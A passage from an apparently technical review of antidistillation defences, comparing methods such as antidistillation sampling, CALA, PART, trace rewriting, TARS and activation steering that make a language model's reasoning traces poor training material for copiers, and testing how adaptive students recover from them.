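| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.5 | 41.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.9 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4 | 25.8 | 23.6 |

Three of the five students did worse with the defended logits than with no logits at all, but the largest Qwen student kept more than half of its gain. On MATH, every student trained on defended logits scored below the solutions-only baseline, and the teacher's own score fell by 3.4 points.

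The 12-point drop that Fang and colleagues highlight for the 1.5-billion-parameter student came from one distillation method. When the student was trained on the same defended logits with the standard method, it scored 58.5%, almost eight points higher. They also tuned the learning rates without the defence and reused them for the defended runs, which probably made the defence look stronger.

Another limitation is that the defence had little to take away, since logits added at most about six points to what these students could learn from the solutions. All the students learned from probabilities, which a provider can decline to return, so the method would be most useful to a service whose customers need those probabilities.

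### When usefulness and protection conflict

Dao and colleagues' own defence, the conflict-aware logit adapter (CALA), again protects text. They freeze the whole teacher and add a small adapter network, which they train to take the teacher's last internal state and output a correction to the logits.

The first of the correction's two goals is to stay close to the original teacher. One part of the loss for this goal penalises departures from the teacher's usual probabilities, and another keeps the output compatible with what a middle layer of the teacher would predict. Dao and colleagues found that this second part helps the text stay fluent.

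The second goal is to make the text train a proxy student poorly. Each training step moves the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's traces. The step then updates the adapter to bring the teacher's probabilities closer to this worse proxy's, with more weight on tokens where the proxy is uncertain, and discards the change to the proxy. Antidistillation sampling also favours tokens that a worse proxy prefers, but it makes its proxy worse at solving held-out problems rather than at predicting the teacher's traces.

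DOGe trains the teacher to move away from a proxy, with no limit on how far. CALA instead trains the teacher to move towards a proxy and compares probabilities only over the proxy's 50 most likely tokens, so its loss doesn't reward nonsense words.

The conflict in CALA's name is between the gradients of the two goals. Sometimes a step that keeps the teacher useful also makes its text worse for the proxy, and sometimes it undoes the protection. A fixed weight such as DOGe's $\lambda$ can't adjust to both cases. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the usefulness loss and $g_a$ the gradient of the protection loss. CALA first measures how much of the protection gradient the usefulness gradient already contains:

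$$c = \frac{g_u \cdot g_a}{g_a \cdot g_a}$$

If $c$ is at least 0.5, the training step follows $g_u$ unchanged. Otherwise, CALA adds $(0.5 - c)\,g_a$ to it. If $g_a = (1, 0)$, three possible usefulness gradients give:

| $g_u$ | $c$ | Multiple of $g_a$ added | Combined gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | (0.6, 0.3) |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.3) |
| (−0.4, 0.3) | −0.4 | 0.9 | (0.5, 0.3) |

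The first gradient already meets the protection requirement, so the rule leaves it unchanged. The others get the smallest correction that raises $c$ to 0.5. Dao and colleagues prove that the corrected direction is the closest one to $g_u$ that meets the requirement, and that a small enough step along it reduces the protection loss. The guarantee applies to the loss computed with the proxy, so experiments are still needed to show whether the method impairs a real student's training.

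The provider can also multiply the adapter's correction by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 when the model is running. This changes the strength of the defence without retraining, which isn't possible with DOGe.

### CALA against antidistillation sampling

Dao and colleagues trained the adapter on 6,800 maths problems with the teacher's answers, using Qwen2.5-1.5B as the proxy. They then trained a Llama-3.2-3B student on GSM8K traces that the same DeepSeek teacher produced under each defence. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over three runs, at four strengths.

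| Strength | CALA teacher | CALA student | Antidistillation sampling teacher | Antidistillation sampling student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 89.4 | 56.1 | 89.2 | 60.5 |
| Second | 83.0 | 52.2 | 84.5 | 56.3 |
| Third | 79.9 | 47.7 | 79.1 | 50.8 |
| Highest | 68.2 | 39.2 | 66.3 | 40.4 |

CALA's students scored three to four points lower than the other method's at the first three strengths. At the highest strength, the results varied too much between runs to separate the two methods. With no defence and a sampling temperature of 0.9, the student scored 57.5%, so neither method achieved much at the lowest strength. At the third strength, CALA's student kept about three-tenths of the 14-point gain that undefended traces gave over the 43.5% baseline, but the teacher lost more than nine points.

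The comparison may overstate CALA's advantage. Dao and colleagues sampled from CALA's teacher at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.75, but used 0.9 or 1.0 for antidistillation sampling. Savani and colleagues had used 0.6, and a low temperature protects the steps where the teacher is nearly certain. In Allouah's reproduction, one teacher scored 82% and its student 34%, a much better result than any in the table.

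Dao and colleagues reported single runs on MATH and MMLU. MATH students scored between 10.9% and 14.0% under either defence, against a baseline of 9.7%, which leaves little room for a difference between the defences. On MMLU, CALA at its highest strength lowered the teacher's accuracy to 63.5%, but the student still scored 47.0%, compared with 25.6% before distillation. Antidistillation sampling did better, with the teacher at 62.3% and the student at 43.6%.

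The evidence for the conflict-aware rule is also mixed. When Dao and colleagues replaced the rule, the student scored 42.0% with a teacher whose accuracy was about 67%. With full CALA and similar teacher accuracy, the student scored 34.2%, but that was a favourable run, and the three-run average at that setting was 39.2%. The rule more clearly helped the teacher, which scored 79.2% with it and 50.6% without it at the third strength.

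### Running cost, access and the proxy

All three methods avoid running a proxy once the service is live, but they make different demands on the provider:

| Method | Added cost per token | What the copier sees | How to change the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGe | None | Text | Retrain the last layer |
| Fang and colleagues' matrix | About 0.1% more weights | Every token's probability | Retrain the matrix |
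| CALA | About 15% fewer tokens per second | Text | Adjust $\delta$ |

Dao and colleagues timed CALA and antidistillation sampling on one Nvidia H100 processor. A batch of 64 responses took the undefended teacher 26 seconds, CALA 32 seconds and antidistillation sampling 89 seconds. The timings imply that antidistillation sampling took longer partly because it produced nearly twice as much text. It generated tokens at a little over half the undefended teacher's speed. Its peak memory use was 39 gigabytes, against 20 for the other two.

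Li and colleagues suggest that DOGe could also protect models whose weights are public, because the defence is part of the model. That seems optimistic, since DOGe changes only the last layer. Someone with the weights could retrain that layer, or replace it with the original if an undefended version was ever released.

All of these methods still depend on a proxy student, though during training instead of during use. As with antidistillation sampling, the proxies in these experiments shared the teacher's vocabulary. Fang and colleagues found that the protection carried over only partly to other students. When students trained on the altered logits, the defence lowered the proxies' GSM8K scores by an average of 8.8 points, but other students' scores by only 4.5. These other students came from the same model families as the proxies, so the defence might affect less closely related students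 even less.

Replacing CALA's 1.5-billion-parameter proxy with a 3-billion-parameter one gave a similar trade-off. Changing the student mattered more. A Gemma student did worse under CALA than under antidistillation sampling at all four strengths. At the highest strength, a Qwen2.5-3B student scored 67.7% under CALA, more than its teacher's 65.1%, and only 54.3% under antidistillation sampling. But antidistillation sampling had used Qwen2.5-3B as its proxy, so its proxy and the student were the same model in that test.

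## Can reasoning text be rewritten so that it reads well but teaches badly?

Antidistillation sampling and CALA interfere with the teacher while it is working on the problem, so making them stronger lowers the teacher's accuracy. A provider could instead let the teacher finish, keep its answer and edit only the reasoning before showing it to anyone. The edited trace would have to be clear to a person but poor training material. This may be possible because a person can read the whole trace and go back over it, while a student model learns to produce it one token at a time, from left to right.

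### Removing self-talk and moving conclusions

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, built a method called PART on this difference. It turns self-talk such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see" into plain statements, and it moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. Here is how it might change an invented trace for the problem of Betty's wallet:

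| Version | Trace |
|---|---|
| Original | Okay, let's see. Betty has half of $100, so $50. Her grandparents give twice $15, which is $30. Wait, I need her parents' $15 too. 50 + 15 + 30 = 95, so she still needs $5. |
| Edited | Betty still needs $5. She has half of $100, which is $50. Her grandparents give twice $15, which is $30, and her parents give $15. 50 + 15 + 30 = 95. |

A reader gets almost as much from the edited version as from the original, but a student trained on it must learn to write "$5" before working anything out, so it learns to guess first and justify the guess afterwards. This is a poor way to solve longer problems, because a language model does a limited amount of computation per token and solves them by writing down intermediate steps and building on them.

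The case for removing self-talk is less straightforward. When a student trains on a token $y$, the size of the gradient on its logits depends on the probabilities $p$ it gave to $y$ and to the alternatives:

$$\|\nabla\|^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i^2$$

If the student gave the right token a probability of 0.98 and one other token 0.02, this comes to 0.0008. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 instead, this comes to 1.62, about 2,000 times as much. Ding and colleagues found that students gave low probabilities to words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" throughout training. These words therefore had a disproportionate effect on the student's weights, and the researchers argue that removing them disrupts learning.

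The argument shows that self-talk affects training, but not that it helps. It probably does help, because "Wait" often marks the point where a model stops to check its work, as in Betty's trace, and a student that never sees such points may not learn to check. If the words were only filler, removing them might even help the student learn from the rest. Ding and colleagues did not test the two edits separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

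They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the traces in segments, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do the same. With a teacher the size of DeepSeek-R1, the small model adds about 4% to the computation. The table shows students' accuracy in per cent after training on about 17,000 original or edited traces. AIME 2024 is a difficult US school mathematics competition, and the average also includes one coding benchmark and one graduate-level science benchmark.

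| Student | MATH-500, original → edited | AIME 2024, original → edited | Average of four, original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.6 → 59.1 | 15.0 → 8.8 | 32.4 → 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 89.0 → 80.0 | 32.7 → 22.1 | 49.9 → 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.1 → 70.9 | 21.0 → 12.3 | 46.0 → 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6 → 82.3 | 43.8 → 25.8 | 60.8 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7 → 89.7 | 54.2 → 46.9 | 69.8 → 63.7 |

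These students are much larger than those in most experiments on antidistillation sampling, and every one of them did worse on every benchmark. More data didn't make up for the edits. The 7-billion-parameter maths student averaged 43.6% after training on 114,000 edited traces from another collection, less than it had reached with 17,000 originals. Still, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 89.7% on MATH-500, which would probably satisfy a copier.

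PART also comes closest to producing reasoning text that reads well. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the edited traces about as informative as the originals.

### Asking a language model to spoil the trace

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* takes a blunter approach. The provider tells a second language model to rewrite the finished trace so that it is unhelpful for distillation but keeps the correct answer. In the main experiments, the teacher was the usual 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, about 17 times as large.

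The researchers also searched for a better instruction, using another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to propose candidates. To score each one, they had the rewriter apply it to 100 GSM8K traces, fine-tuned three proxy students on the results and measured how far the students' accuracy fell. After five rounds, the best instruction, which did not mention distillation, was to restate the reasoning in "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon".

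For comparison, they tried optimising the text directly. A language model represents each token by an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Let $E$ be the embeddings of a trace, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be a proxy student's loss on held-out problems after one training step on that trace. The method repeatedly moves $E$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$E \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\bigl(E + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_E \mathcal{L})\bigr)$$

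Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every number within $\epsilon$ of its original value. After ten steps, the method replaces each altered embedding with the nearest real token and leaves the final answer unchanged. Computing this gradient requires second derivatives, which take a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried a less demanding version that raises the proxy's loss on the trace itself. Another version added noise to the proxy's weights to make the changes depend less on one particular model.

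All the methods hurt students, but the prompts hurt them much more than the gradient methods did. The paper doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that the gradient methods could make only small changes. They altered just over 100 tokens in an average GSM8K trace and kept close to the original embeddings, so the steps stayed in the same order. A rewriter can change every sentence and leave steps out. Another possible reason is that the gradient methods estimate the effect of a single training step on a proxy, whereas the prompt search trained its proxies fully and tested them. The search can't be the whole explanation, though, because the plain prompt beat the gradient methods without it.

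The table gives students' accuracy in per cent with the optimised prompt. The "answers only" columns cover students trained on the final answers without the reasoning.

| Student | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, rewritten | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, original | MATH, rewritten | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
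| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

These students learned little more from the rewritten traces than they would have from bare answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, they scored close to 10%, which is what guessing would give. They may reason badly, or they may produce dense prose until they run out of space and have to guess.

The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K, and by more on MATH and MMLU-Pro. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the much stronger rewriter was correcting the teacher's mistakes. A provider that owned the 120-billion-parameter model would have used it to answer the questions in the first place. The fairer tests used models of equal size as teacher and rewriter, with Llama-3.2-3B as the student on GSM8K:

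| Teacher and rewriter | Teacher, original → rewritten | Student, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters each | 88.8 → 88.1 | 57.7 → 30.2 |
| 120 billion parameters each | 93.5 → 93.3 | 54.5 → 19.9 |

These are still excellent results. If this student's accuracy before distillation was roughly 30% to 35%, as it seems to have been in Savani and colleagues' experiments, then even the smaller rewriter's traces did not improve a passive student, and the teacher's accuracy fell by less than a point. Antidistillation sampling made traces this unhelpful only when the teacher's accuracy fell sharply.

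In what may be the most informative experiment, the trace-rewriting team told the teacher to solve each problem in the same dense, technical style from the start, with no separate rewriting. This failed, as students learned from these traces almost as well as from normal ones, scoring within three points. The teacher may not have followed the instruction, but if it did, the result suggests that difficult vocabulary does little harm by itself. A rewriter already has the answer, so it can leave out steps that a model still solving the problem needs to write down.

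### Merging the steps

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, deliberately hide reasoning steps. Their method, SGRE, uses a small language model to reduce the finished trace to a list of brief claims and record which claims depend on which. A program then merges claims that depend on the same earlier ones, and claims that form a chain, up to a maximum size. The teacher turns the merged claims back into prose, with instructions to write densely and omit the intermediate working, and the program attaches the original answer.

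For Betty, the claims might be that she has $50, her parents give $15, her grandparents give $30, the total is $95, and she still needs $5. The first two don't depend on any earlier claim, so the program merges them. The grandparents' gift and the total then follow in a chain, so it can merge those too. The user might read, "Betty's existing funds, together with her family's contributions, leave a shortfall of $5." The sentence is true and easy to read, but nobody could learn the arithmetic from it.

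The design borrows from cognitive load theory, which holds that poor presentation uses up mental capacity that a learner needs for the material. The theory is about human working memory, so it may be a good source of ideas, but it is not evidence that a neural network will learn less. That evidence comes from experiments, in which Li, Pan and colleagues report that SGRE reduces what students learn more than antidistillation sampling or DOGe does, without changing the teacher's answers.

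### Deleting the sentences that direct the reasoning

*Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes deleting a few selected sentences from the reasoning trace and leaving the rest unchanged. Its method, Thought Anchor Removals or TARS (TraceGuard in an earlier version), is based on research into "thought anchors", which are sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. Many of them set out a plan, express a doubt or start a check, as in "Wait, I made a mistake", and contain no calculation.

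To find the anchors, the defender looks at the teacher's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text the model draws on as it writes. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some keep returning to a few sentences. The defender identifies these heads once for each teacher, then scores each sentence in a new trace by the average attention it receives through them from sentences more than four places later.

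The defender also sorts sentences into types by keywords, such as "wait" for doubt and "alternatively" for planning. TARS deletes expressions of doubt first, then plans, then checks, then anything else except the statement of the problem and the final answer. The attention score only determines the order within each type. The experiments deleted between 5 and 30 sentences per trace.

Deleting sentences can make the text confusing. If the teacher wrote a wrong sum, then "Wait, that's not right", then the correct sum, deleting the middle sentence leaves two sums without indicating which is correct.

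Students generally did worse with more deletions, both on MATH and GSM8K and on a harder maths dataset with a larger teacher. But the method had no effect on students' MMLU-Pro accuracy and little on the smallest Llama student's MATH accuracy, which was already very low. With ten deletions per trace, a Gemma student scored 11.9% on MATH. A student trained on traces from antidistillation sampling scored lower, at 7.9%, but its teacher had solved only 37% of the training problems, compared with 56% for the teacher in the TARS experiment.

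As a control, the researchers deleted random sentences, which harmed the student much less. So the damage comes from which sentences are deleted, not just from shortening the trace. But the control doesn't show that the attention scores matter. TARS picks sentences by type first, so a program that deleted every sentence containing "wait" might do nearly as well.

The other aim of TARS is to be hard to notice, since a copier who can recognise altered traces can throw them away. *Hiding in Plain Sight* gives a mathematical limit on how far deletion moves the text from the teacher's normal output. If the model's next token depends only on the last $m$ tokens, and every token always has a probability of at least $\gamma$, then $k$ deletions produce a divergence of at most

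$$\mathrm{KL} \le k\,m\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The limit grows in proportion to the number of deletions, but it is far too loose to reassure a defender. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\gamma$ can't exceed 0.00001. If $m$ is 100, ten deletions give a limit of about 11,500, which doesn't rule out text that anyone could see had been altered.

The measurements are more useful, and the table shows some of them for MATH. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, relative to the teacher's normal traces. Wording distance measures how much the phrases in each trace differ from those in the original, and is zero when they match. The last column is a language model's rating out of 5.

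| Defence | Teacher accuracy (%) | Relative perplexity | Wording distance | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 1.00 | – | 4.62 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.08 | 53.8 | 1.02 | 0.23 | 4.44 |
| Antidistillation sampling, λ = 0.11 | 49.2 | 1.07 | 0.40 | 4.01 |
| TARS, 5 deletions | 54.7 | 1.24 | 0.03 | 4.34 |
| TARS, 10 deletions | 54.7 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 4.05 |
| TARS, 30 deletions | 54.7 | 2.75 | 0.33 | 2.56 |

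TARS keeps more of the original wording, but its perplexity is higher because the remaining sentences no longer follow on from each other. Perplexity matters more for detection because a copier can calculate it from the altered trace alone, whereas measuring the wording distance requires the original, which the copier doesn't have. Antidistillation sampling can instead be detected by its repetition. At $\lambda = 0.11$ on the MATH training problems, nearly 60% of its traces contained long repetitions, compared with 1% of undefended ones.

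The equivalent comparison on GSM8K is unfair to antidistillation sampling because even its weakest setting lowered the teacher's accuracy to 38.6%, whereas Allouah had kept the same teacher at 82% with a smaller $\lambda$. The comparison also included excessive strengths of TARS. At 30 deletions, the short traces had almost nothing left and were rated 1.06, but the teacher's official accuracy stayed at 88.9% because the answer was still there.

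### Changing the style from inside the model

Rewriting takes time because a second model has to process every trace. *Antidistillation is Cheap* avoids this step by changing the teacher's style as it writes. It uses a form of activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way.

To find the pattern for a style, the researchers had the teacher, Gemma 3 12B, answer 200 questions normally and again in that style. At each layer they averaged the activations over each answer and took the average difference between the two sets. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a vector $\hat v$. While the model is writing, the defence changes the activation $x$ at selected layers to

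$$\tilde x = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\hat v$$

so $\alpha$ is the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's own size. The experiments used values between 0.03 and 0.10 and stopped pushing after the first 50 to 150 tokens. Without a cut-off, one style sent the model into endless rambling.

The four styles were "scratchpad" (informal thinking aloud), "distractor" (an opening on an unrelated topic), "dead-end" (a wrong method tried before the right one) and "jargon" (obscure technical language). The provider picks one at random for each request, which makes the pattern harder to learn. It rewrites the reasoning only for accounts it already suspects, so other users should see normal answers.

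With the styles mixed evenly, GSM8K accuracy fell by about 9% to 11% for three of the four students and by 6% to 7% for the strongest, Qwen3-8B. Results on MATH were similar, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed little. The distractor style alone harmed students much more, cutting one student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%, and the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any other. Jargon was not the most harmful style on either maths benchmark, which fits the trace-rewriting team's finding that dense language does little damage when the model is still working through the problem.

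Preparing all the vectors took under five minutes, and generation was as fast as normal on standard serving software. But the defence has to be applied to most of a copier's requests to work. Students did about as well when half of the responses were steered as when none were, and the damage became marked only at 75%.

### Why paraphrasing failed in DistillGuard

All of these papers report that their own defence works. Jiang (2026), who was not proposing a new defence, tested several simple ones in *DistillGuard* and concluded that most of them fail. Jiang tried paraphrasing responses at three strengths, replacing some with plausible but wrong ones, removing the reasoning, and cutting responses short. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its long-reasoning mode turned off, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts covering maths, code and general requests.

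The table shows the student's results. HumanEval+ tests programming, and MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

| Training material | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval+ (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 94.5 | 8.04 |
| Undefended responses | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 |
| Wrong answers in 30% of responses | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 |

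Paraphrasing had no measurable effect. The student scored 1.6 points higher on maths than with undefended responses, but on 500 problems that difference could easily be chance. Wrong answers lowered the student's chat score below its starting level but barely affected maths or code. Students seem to learn despite a minority of bad examples, as they did when the steering defence altered only half of the responses.

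Removing the reasoning cut the student's maths score by more than half. The teacher's own MATH-500 score also fell, from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang attributes to the loss of its reasoning. But the teacher had already solved the problems and the defence was only supposed to extract its answers, so correct extraction would have left the score at 78.4%. The extraction or the grading probably went wrong, so the student may have trained on many garbled answers, and 31.4% may overstate the harm of losing the reasoning.

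The first row of the table best explains why Jiang's result differs from those of the other studies. The student scored 68.4% on MATH-500 before distillation and 67.8% after training on undefended responses. Since training on undefended responses did not improve its score, there was no gain for a defence to remove. Jiang's result shows that training on paraphrases does not damage a competent student, but it doesn't show whether paraphrasing would stop a student from learning something new.

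DistillGuard's result differs from PART's because its teacher, with its reasoning mode off, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct little new to learn. A strong student can still learn from reasoning traces and be harmed by edits to them. In PART's experiments, the same model reached 83.1% on MATH-500 after training on long reasoning traces, but 70.9% when PART had edited them. If Jiang's 68.4% is a fair baseline for those experiments, which used different test settings, the edits removed about five-sixths of the gain. The trace-rewriting paper also tested two capable students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both did worse on rewritten traces.

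Jiang suggests that copying may have been easier because the teacher and student belong to the same model family. That is possible, but a shared family doesn't protect a student from rewriting. In the trace-rewriting experiments, the Qwen2.5-1.5B student lost more accuracy than either Llama student, even though its teacher was built on a Qwen model. Jiang's choice of paraphraser, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, may matter more. It meant the student learned from text in its own style, which is probably the easiest kind to learn from.

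Training settings could also explain some of the gap. The trace-rewriting students trained for four passes through the data, compared with three for Jiang's student, and at two and a half times the learning rate. More aggressive training overwrites more of what a student learned earlier, so bad traces would do more damage.

The remaining difference is the rewriter's task. Jiang's paraphraser had to keep the content correct and had no reason to make it less instructive. He concludes that a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the training value, but stresses that he observed this in one setting and has not proved it. The other studies mostly agree with him about wording. For instance, when a larger Qwen model put the steered traces back into plain language, students learned well from them again, so the useful steps must still have been there.

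PART is the exception, because it keeps nearly all the information and still harms students. It does so partly by reordering that information, which matters much more to a model that must write each step before using it than to a person who can read the whole page. The larger drops in student performance came from rewriters that were free to obscure or omit the working, which users would also have trouble following.

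## Do the defences hold against a student that adapts?

Most of the language-model experiments so far used a passive student, which trains on every trace as it arrives. Real copiers have no reason to train this way. After paying for thousands of responses, they will probably read a few and notice if some end in a page of one repeated word. Nasty teachers looked strong until other researchers changed how the student learned. In 2026, two teams gave antidistillation sampling the same kind of test, and it lost most of its protection.

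### A game between teacher and student

Allouah treats distillation as a game. Each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a value $v(x,y)$, which is high if training on that output would make the student better at the task the copier cares about. The mathematics works for any of several definitions of this value.

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the teacher's normal distribution over outputs and $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ the altered distribution that it releases. Let $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ be the distribution that the student effectively trains on, after ignoring some outputs and giving extra weight to others. The teacher moves first, and the student responds:

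$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\ \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{eff}}}\bigl[v(x,y)\bigr]$$

Each side has a budget, measured as an average KL divergence over prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}})\le\rho$$

The teacher's budget, $\varepsilon$, protects users by heavily penalising text that the original model would almost never write. The student's budget, $\rho$, limits how selective the student can be, and a passive student has a budget of zero. Training on only a fraction $f$ of the outputs uses $\ln(1/f)$ of the student's budget, so keeping the best half uses about 0.69. The student can't train on anything the teacher never released, however large its budget.

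If one side's choice is fixed, the other side's best response has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda v},\qquad \pi_{\text{eff}}^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{rel}}\,e^{\eta v}$$

The teacher shifts probability away from valuable outputs, and the student shifts it back. A larger budget allows a larger $\lambda$ or $\eta$.

Antidistillation sampling essentially applies the teacher's response one token at a time. The value of an output is then the negative of Savani and colleagues' penalty.

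Substituting the first best response into the second gives $\pi_{\text{eff}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(\eta-\lambda)v}$. If the student uses the same values as the defender and sets $\eta=\lambda$, the two exponentials cancel and the defence disappears. Take the earlier example of the first word in a solution to the problem of Betty's wallet, where $\lambda$ was 0.5 and the penalties were −1, 2 and 0:

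| First word | Undefended traces | Defended traces | Weight per trace | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 28% | 1.65 | 60% |
| Alright | 30% | 64% | 0.37 | 30% |
| Betty | 10% | 8% | 1.00 | 10% |

Real copiers can't cancel the defence exactly, because they don't know the defender's values and have to weight each trace as a whole, good and bad words together. But they can still recover much of what the defence took away without cancelling it exactly.

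The teacher's formula is also only half of a solution, because it assumes that the student will not respond. Suppose that one defended teacher's answers to a question all have a value of 0, while another's are worth 2 half the time and −2 the other half. A passive student gets the same average from both. An adaptive student with $\eta=1$ puts 98% of its weight on the second teacher's good answers and gets an average of 1.93. A teacher that expects such a student should therefore avoid releasing even a few valuable answers. Allouah proves that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies, in which (outside some limiting cases) the teacher minimises

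$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\ln\sum_y\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}\Bigr]$$

This quantity grows quickly when a question has any very valuable answers. Neither of the two defences in Allouah's main experiments minimises it.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a broader game, in which the student may choose any training procedure from a permitted set, including one that edits the traces first. This is closer to what a copier would do, but it is too general to yield a simple rule for either side. Allouah's version is solvable because it restricts the student to selection.

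### Product of experts

Because gradients are costly to work with during generation, Allouah also tried a cheaper measure of value, which is how much more probable an output is under the teacher than under a proxy student:

$$v_{\text{gap}}(x,y)=\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{stu}}(y\mid x)$$

A large gap may mean that the teacher knows something the proxy doesn't. With this value, the teacher's best response simplifies:

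$$\pi_{\text{rel}}^{*}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda(\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}-\ln\pi_{\text{stu}})}=\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\lambda}$$

The defence raises each of the two models' probabilities to a power and multiplies the results, so Allouah calls it a product of experts. In the experiments, $\gamma$ is the proxy's weight. The teacher is undefended at $\gamma=0$, and the user gets only the proxy's output at $\gamma=1$.

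Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two candidates for the next token, and the proxy assigns them 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights, the products are $\sqrt{0.8\times0.4}\approx0.57$ and $\sqrt{0.2\times0.6}\approx0.35$, which rescale to about 0.62 and 0.38. The first token is still more likely, but its probability has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.62.

The method applies this rule at each token to approximate the rule for whole responses. It needs one forward pass through the proxy and no gradients, so it takes less compute than antidistillation sampling.

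It shares a drawback with DOGe, because a gap between the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities often means the proxy is wrong. In the earlier subtraction example, the teacher gave the correct "5" a probability of 0.98 and the proxy gave it 0.6. If both models put the remaining probability on "15", a product of experts with $\gamma=0.65$ lowers the probability of "5" to 0.84 at a temperature of 1.

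Allouah's main results use a $\gamma$ of 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.75 on MATH, so the 3-billion-parameter proxy had more influence on each word than the 7-billion-parameter teacher. The combination probably stayed accurate because the proxy, Qwen2.5-3B, is quite good at school maths. With a proxy that was very bad at the task, the same weight would presumably reduce accuracy much more.

### What reweighting recovered

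Allouah tested both defences by training a passive and an adaptive student on the same traces with the same settings. The adaptive student also had held-out examples of the task, and at each training step it gave more weight to traces whose gradients would reduce its loss on those examples. It sent no extra queries and did not edit the traces, so a copier willing to do more could do at least as well.

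The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark and teacher | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, undefended | 87 | 57 | 57 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 |
| MATH, undefended | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| MATH, product of experts | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 |

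On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points, and reweighting recovered 18 of them. If this student's undistilled baseline is around 30% to 35%, as Savani and colleagues' results suggest, the passive student gained almost nothing from the defended traces, while the adaptive one kept about four-fifths of the normal gain. The defence therefore lowered the adaptive student's accuracy by only five points, and it reduced the provider's own accuracy by the same amount.

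In the undefended control rows, reweighting did nothing for students, so it isn't just a better way to train. It helps because defended traces vary in quality and the student can identify the more useful ones. For example, one low-scoring trace starts with a sensible remark about a spaceship's speed and then repeats the word "raiding".

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling looks better than the product of experts against a passive student but worse against an adaptive one, though the two-point difference in the adaptive case is within the noise of three runs. The MATH results are even noisier. Adaptive students there scored about two points below students trained on undefended outputs, which is weak evidence that the defences still work, although this student's score never had much room to fall.

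The adaptive student may only have been learning to ignore obviously garbled text. To check this, Allouah regenerated the GSM8K traces at slightly different strengths and filtered them for the passive student, removing any trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated one token more than eight times in a row.

| Teacher | Passive, all traces | Passive, filtered traces | Adaptive, all traces |
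|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | 33 | 35 | 51 |
| Product of experts | 31 | 37 | 49 |

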